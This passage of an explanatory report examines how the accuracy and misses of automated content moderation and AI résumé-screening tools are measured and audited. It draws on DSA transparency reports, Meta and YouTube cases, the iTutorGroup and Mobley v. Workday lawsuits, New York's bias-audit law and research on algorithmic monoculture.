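YouTube's recall of 0.15% is hard to interpret. Such a low figure would make sense if people decided nearly every removal of user content, but YouTube attributes far more of its actions to automation in its report than in its entries in the EU's public database. At the calculated prevalence, a filter that removed nothing would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%. Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same set of items, because the first two would imply an accuracy of at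 least 88%.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the new format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. The recall figures are not comparable, because a platform that tests its filter on ordinary posts will look worse than one that tests only on violations it has already found. The current rules therefore give platforms a reason to choose the second method, which is less informative.

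Only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official EU languages. X reported figures for seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Results by country can hide poor performance in a minority language.

The template has no field for the number of misses, so no platform had to report it. It also has no field for the size of the sample behind a recall figure. The closest thing to a count of misses is the number of restrictions a platform newly imposed after a complaint, which includes only posts that somebody complained about.

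Outsiders can't use the EU's public database to fill the gap either. The eight platforms submitted about 630 million records of moderation decisions for the second half of 2025, but the records don't identify the posts, so a researcher can't check whether a removal was correct. Many decisions are also missing. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on user content on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database contained about 170,000. X reported about 21 million and submitted none of them.

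### Two missed harms and a wrongful removal

In December 2025, the non-profit Reset Tech identified more than 150 YouTube channels that spread fake videos attacking Britain's Labour Party. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times in 2025* (2025) describes the channels as an attempt to profit from political division with AI-generated content. YouTube said it enforces its policies consistently and was working with Reset Tech on the findings.

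Some of those views may not have broken YouTube's rules, but the case shows how a large audience can barely affect a violation rate. On a platform with ten trillion views a year, 1.2 billion views would be 0.012% of the total. YouTube's published ranges are usually 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points wide, so even that many violations might not have visibly changed its rate. Reset Tech found the channels by looking for a coordinated pattern, which a reviewer judging one sampled view at a time could easily miss.

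Harmful posts can also stay up after someone reports them. HateAid (2025), which supports people who face online abuse, found that platforms removed only about half of the illegal content it reported, even after it filed complaints and in many cases went to an independent dispute body. YouTube removed about a third. HateAid chose the posts and judged them illegal itself, so the platforms may have had defensible reasons for keeping some of them. The result also doesn't cover posts that nobody reported. But a better detection model wouldn't have helped with the reported posts, because the platforms already knew about them.

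Meta disclosed the wrongful removals itself. Its March 2026 integrity report said that a bug had more than doubled its false positives during a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025, but didn't give the number of affected posts. For the previous quarter, Meta had reported wrongly removing less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted, and it said that its rate of mistakes stayed consistent apart from the bug. For scale, 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. Users could have noticed that their own posts were gone, but only Meta could see that errors had doubled across the platform.

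### The shift to automated moderation

Automation already handles most removals on some platforms. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, and its automated systems detected and took down 186.6 million of them, or 91%. TikTok later reinstated about 9 million videos.

After announcing in January 2025 that it would allow more speech, Meta limited proactive automated detection to violations of its most serious policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Removals fell, while the measured prevalence of violent content and harassment on Facebook rose. Later that year, Meta began testing more advanced AI systems, and in March 2026 it said it was starting to deploy them.

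Meta presented the drop in wrongful removals as progress, and its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) credits "more targeted deployment of automated systems". Social Media Today objects that a platform removing much less will naturally make fewer mistakes. Suppose a platform cuts its removals from a million to 500,000 while its precision stays at 90%. Wrongful removals fall from 100,000 to 50,000 with no improvement in the filter, and 450,000 rule-breaking posts that the platform would previously have removed stay up.

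Social Media Today also cites a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying and concludes that more users are seeing bullying. The drop alone doesn't prove this, since the proactive rate should fall when a platform chooses to rely more on user reports. The rise in measured prevalence is better evidence, although Meta attributed part of the rise to a spike in violations in March.

The main argument for automation is speed. Fewer people see a harmful post if the platform removes it within minutes, and moderators can't read everything users upload. Newer models may also be better at using context. In 2021 Facebook explained that it set a high threshold for automatic removal because posts that describe or condemn hate speech can look like hate speech. A model that could distinguish the two would let a platform catch more harmful posts without removing more legitimate ones. Meta says that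 language models helped reduce the prevalence of nudity on Facebook between late 2025 and mid-2026.

One argument against relying on automation is that a single fault can affect a huge number of posts before anyone notices, as Meta's bug did. Another is that moderators' decisions supply the labels that reveal an AI's errors, so if moderators review fewer posts, the platform gets fewer labels unless it pays for them separately.

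The risk of mismeasurement grows when AI also labels the sample. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 views go to rule-breaking posts, and a new model removes the posts behind 30 of them. People labelling a fresh sample would find the other 70. The same model, using the same threshold, would find none, because it would already have removed every post it recognised. The published rate would fall to zero even though 70 of the original 100 views remained.

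Meta's own figures may have a milder version of this problem. In March 2026 it said that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, and the next report showed the fall in nudity. Some of that fall could therefore come from the change in labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* describes one safeguard, checking the labelling model against items with trusted labels. Those items need to include harmful posts that the removal model missed.

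## Job applications

A large employer may receive hundreds of applications for one job, and its recruiting software can remove most of them before a recruiter opens any. Applicants first answer knockout questions on the application form, such as whether they have a driving licence, and a wrong answer ends the application. A rule-based filter then checks the form and the résumé against conditions the employer set, such as a degree or a minimum number of years in a similar job. The software ranks the remaining applicants by score, and the recruiter reads from the top until they have enough people to interview.

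A language model can replace either the filter or the score. It compares the whole résumé with the job description, so it can recognise that someone who "paid 40 staff every month" has payroll experience, which a keyword rule would miss.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a group of similar jobs, and 100 of them would do the work well.

| Stage | Applicants removed | Suitable applicants removed |
|---|---|---|
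| Knockout questions | 300 | 10 |
| Rule-based filter | 300 | 20 |
| Ranked too low to be read | 300 | 30 |

The recruiter reads the other 100 applications, 40 of them from suitable people. The ranking kept 40 of the 70 suitable applicants who reached it, so its recall is 57%. Recall for the whole process is 40%. An audit of the ranking alone could find at most half of the 60 misses.

The 300 people at the bottom of the ranking may never get a rejection, and the software may list them as "under review" until the job closes. They still count as discarded, because no person will read their applications. Whether an application is read also depends on how many others apply. If 2,000 similar people had applied and the recruiter still read 100, someone ranked 90th might have ranked 180th and gone unread.

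More than 11,500 organisations use recruiting software from Workday, which offers a scoring feature called Candidate Skills Match. According to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the feature extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". A recruiter who opened only the strong and good matches would also skip every application the tool had failed to score.

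### The birth-date rule at iTutorGroup

iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sued the company in 2022. It alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. EEOC (2023) put the number of qualified applicants rejected this way at more than 200.

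One applicant exposed the rule by applying twice, according to the complaint. She first used her real birth date, and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview, HR Dive reports.

iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000, which is less than $1,825 per person on average. It denied the allegations and argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the age discrimination law doesn't cover. It had already stopped hiring in the United States. If it starts again, the settlement requires it to interview the applicants it allegedly rejected because of age, which would also show how many of them it would have wanted.

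The EEOC alleged that the filter used a simple rule, so changing one field was enough to reveal it. A learned model might instead infer age from a graduation year or the length of a career, so an applicant who changed only the birth date could get the same low score twice.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that employers that screened applicants with Workday's AI turned him down for every one of more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs say the tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

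A hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that average rate, an applicant would have about a 0.04% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. With a 2% chance of an offer per application, which is plausible for competitive jobs, that figure rises to 13%. A rejection within hours suggests that nobody read the application, but it could come from a knockout question as easily as from an AI score.

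Workday denies the claims. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the AI compares only the qualifications in an application with those the employer asked for.

No court has decided whether the tools discriminate, but Judge Rita Lin has ruled on which claims may proceed. She rejected the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally, but allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. She also rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency, but accepted that it could be liable as an agent of the employers (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

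In May 2025 the judge let the age claim against Workday go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at that stage as a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

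Under the 2025 order, a person was "denied" a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the employer either received that result or never saw the application because Workday rejected it automatically. A low score can therefore count as a denial even without a formal rejection. The judge left open whether anything below "strong" should count. She excluded applicants removed only by criteria the employer chose, because Workday would then be no different from a spreadsheet the employer had sorted. That distinction decides who is liable, but a suitable applicant's application goes unread in both cases.

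Even if the plaintiffs win, the case may not show how many suitable people the software screened out. They have to prove that a specific practice caused a significant difference between groups. The legal injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so they don't have to prove that they were qualified, at least when they ask the court to stop the practice.

### Who has the records

The dispute over evidence shows how hard it would be to audit such a system from outside. Workday stores the applications, but under its contracts each customer owns its own data. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler therefore refused to make Workday hand over customers' applicant data, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Some employers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Clarifies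 Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

The judge also let Workday withhold its bias tests, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, who advise employers, recommend that companies set up their bias tests this way. A company that follows this advice can still fix its filter, but applicants and researchers may never see what the tests found.

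The age claim lacks more basic evidence. In 2025 Judge Lin thought graduation years and work histories could often serve as proxies for age. Workday now says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages and their expert didn't analyse age. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the case. Applicants can hardly supply that evidence themselves, because nobody tells them whether an employer has switched on an AI feature or what score they got.

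Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This shows that employers without the AI also reject people, but it is little evidence of whether the AI rejected more of them. People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their accounts would be mostly of rejections whatever the software did. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants, by age, at both kinds of employer.

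Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in Michigan in August 2025, alleging that its screening software had rejected him for about 150 jobs because of his race. In January 2026, two applicants in California sued Eightfold, which makes screening software. They argued that its scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, which would give applicants a right to see and dispute them. That right could expose misses that no employer would notice, but applicants would still have to show that a low score was wrong.

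### Evidence that suitable people are screened out

The most quoted figure comes from *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. Of more than 2,250 executives surveyed in the United States, Britain and Germany, 88% agreed that their hiring process screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed for middle-skilled jobs. Nearly half of the companies excluded people who had been out of work for more than six months.

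The 88% is the share of employers that think their software rejects qualified applicants. It doesn't measure how many of those applicants are rejected, and the executives had no way to count people they never saw. The figure for employment gaps is more solid because a company can look up its own settings. A gap rule excludes some people who were ill or caring for a relative, along with any who would have done the job badly. In the Workday case, one plaintiff alleges that hiring tools can treat medical leave as a sign of poor health, and Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that the judge let her disability claim proceed in June 2026.

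Experiments with language models can control what differs between two résumés. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had models score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names, experience and education. The models gave higher scores to women, and lower scores to Black men than to similar white men. At a given cut-off score, these differences changed the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

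In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models that seemed fair under simple prompts became biased when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of women over men and Black over white candidates. The college on a résumé was enough to trigger the bias, even when the name didn't suggest the candidate's race or gender. The two studies disagree about Black men, so a result from one model and prompt may not apply to another.

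Like paired tests, these two experiments measured unequal treatment rather than recall. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) comes closer to measuring recall, because it compares résumés that describe the same qualifications in different words. Models tended to choose versions they had written over versions written by people. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If a résumé written by the applicant had a 10% chance of being shortlisted, the model's version would have a chance of about 12% to 16%. When shortlist places are limited, each applicant who gains one this way displaces someone else. Simple countermeasures more than halved the bias.

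All three experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and none measured how anyone performed in a job. Li and colleagues' hiring study had too few performance ratings to provide that evidence.

### Equal selection rates, unequal recall

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The table shows a tool that would get a perfect ratio of 1.

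| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants selected | 200 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 160 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| Misses | 40 | 120 |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |

The tool recognises suitable people in group A but does much worse in group B, perhaps because group B's careers differ from those in its training data. It selects 120 unsuitable people from group B instead of the 120 suitable ones it missed. The audit only counts how many people moved forward, so it can't detect this error.

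The impact ratio can also be low when recall is the same for both groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 in group A and 150 in group B are suitable, and the tool selects 80% of the suitable people in each group and nobody else. The selection rates are 24% and 12%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. A ratio that low is still a good reason to investigate, because the definition of "suitable" may itself be unfair to group B.

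When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore publish a ratio of 1 even if nearly everyone in that 5% came from one group. The audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not have detected the rule alleged at iTutorGroup.

To measure recall, the employer has to examine people it rejected. In the example with 1,000 applicants, 60 of the 900 whose applications went unread are suitable. If the employer interviewed a random 100 of those 900 and found seven suitable people, the 95% interval for the number of misses would be about 26 to 125. The recruiter read applications from 40 suitable people, so recall would be between 24% and 61%. This estimate is imprecise, but it took only 100 interviews. The interviewers should not know whom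 the software rejected.

### Enforcement and record-keeping

New York's law largely leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The missing audits don't prove violations, because an employer may not use such a tool or may judge that its tool influences decisions too little to count. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But in December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible cases at the same companies.

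Federal enforcement has narrowed too. In September 2025, following an executive order President Trump issued that April, the EEOC told its staff to close all investigations based on disparate impact. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves, as Mobley has. The iTutorGroup case alleged deliberate exclusion, so this change would not have blocked it. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

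Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems, including inputs and outputs, for four years. This preserves the records that an audit of rejected applicants needs to sample from, although the rules don't require anyone to take a sample.

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Developers must state how accurate it is, by a measure they consider relevant, and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must assign competent people to oversee it, tell applicants that they use it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months would be too short for many of the audits described here. Mobley's age claim covers applications back to September 2020, and it can take a year or more to learn how well a rejected applicant does in another job. The Act originally applied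 these duties from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### When many employers use the same filter

A suitable applicant whom one employer overlooks can usually apply to another. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one system that gives the person the same score everywhere, the chance is 20%. Each employer still wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants, but all ten now reject the same people.

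Employers that share a filter also lose evidence of its mistakes. If one employer rejects an applicant and another hires them, the applicant's later career can show that the rejection was wrong. When every employer rejects the same people, nobody collects the outcomes that could correct the filter.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many employers algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that employers can make worse hires overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the separate judgements it replaces. Employers that judge separately can catch each other's mistakes, and a shared ranking removes that benefit. Kim and colleagues found that the models they tested made strongly correlated errors when rating résumés, so buying from different suppliers may not make employers' judgements much more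 independent.

How far this has happened is less clear. BIN 1230 reports that two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are Workday customers, but customers on the same platform don't necessarily use the same filter. Workday says two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. By its count, only about 18% of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled any of them. The same person also gets different scores for different job descriptions.

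A few independent employers make a large difference. If eight of the ten employers share a filter and two judge separately, the chance that all ten reject a suitable person falls from 20% to 0.8%. This calculation assumes that an employer hires every suitable person it recognises. Real employers have limited vacancies, which can help overlooked applicants. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, point out that when all employers want the same people, each of those people can accept only one job, so employers have to move further down the list. In their model, a shared ranking also gives more applicants their first choice. But employers moving down the list still reach the lowest-ranked people last, and an employer with a fixed minimum score never reaches anyone below it.
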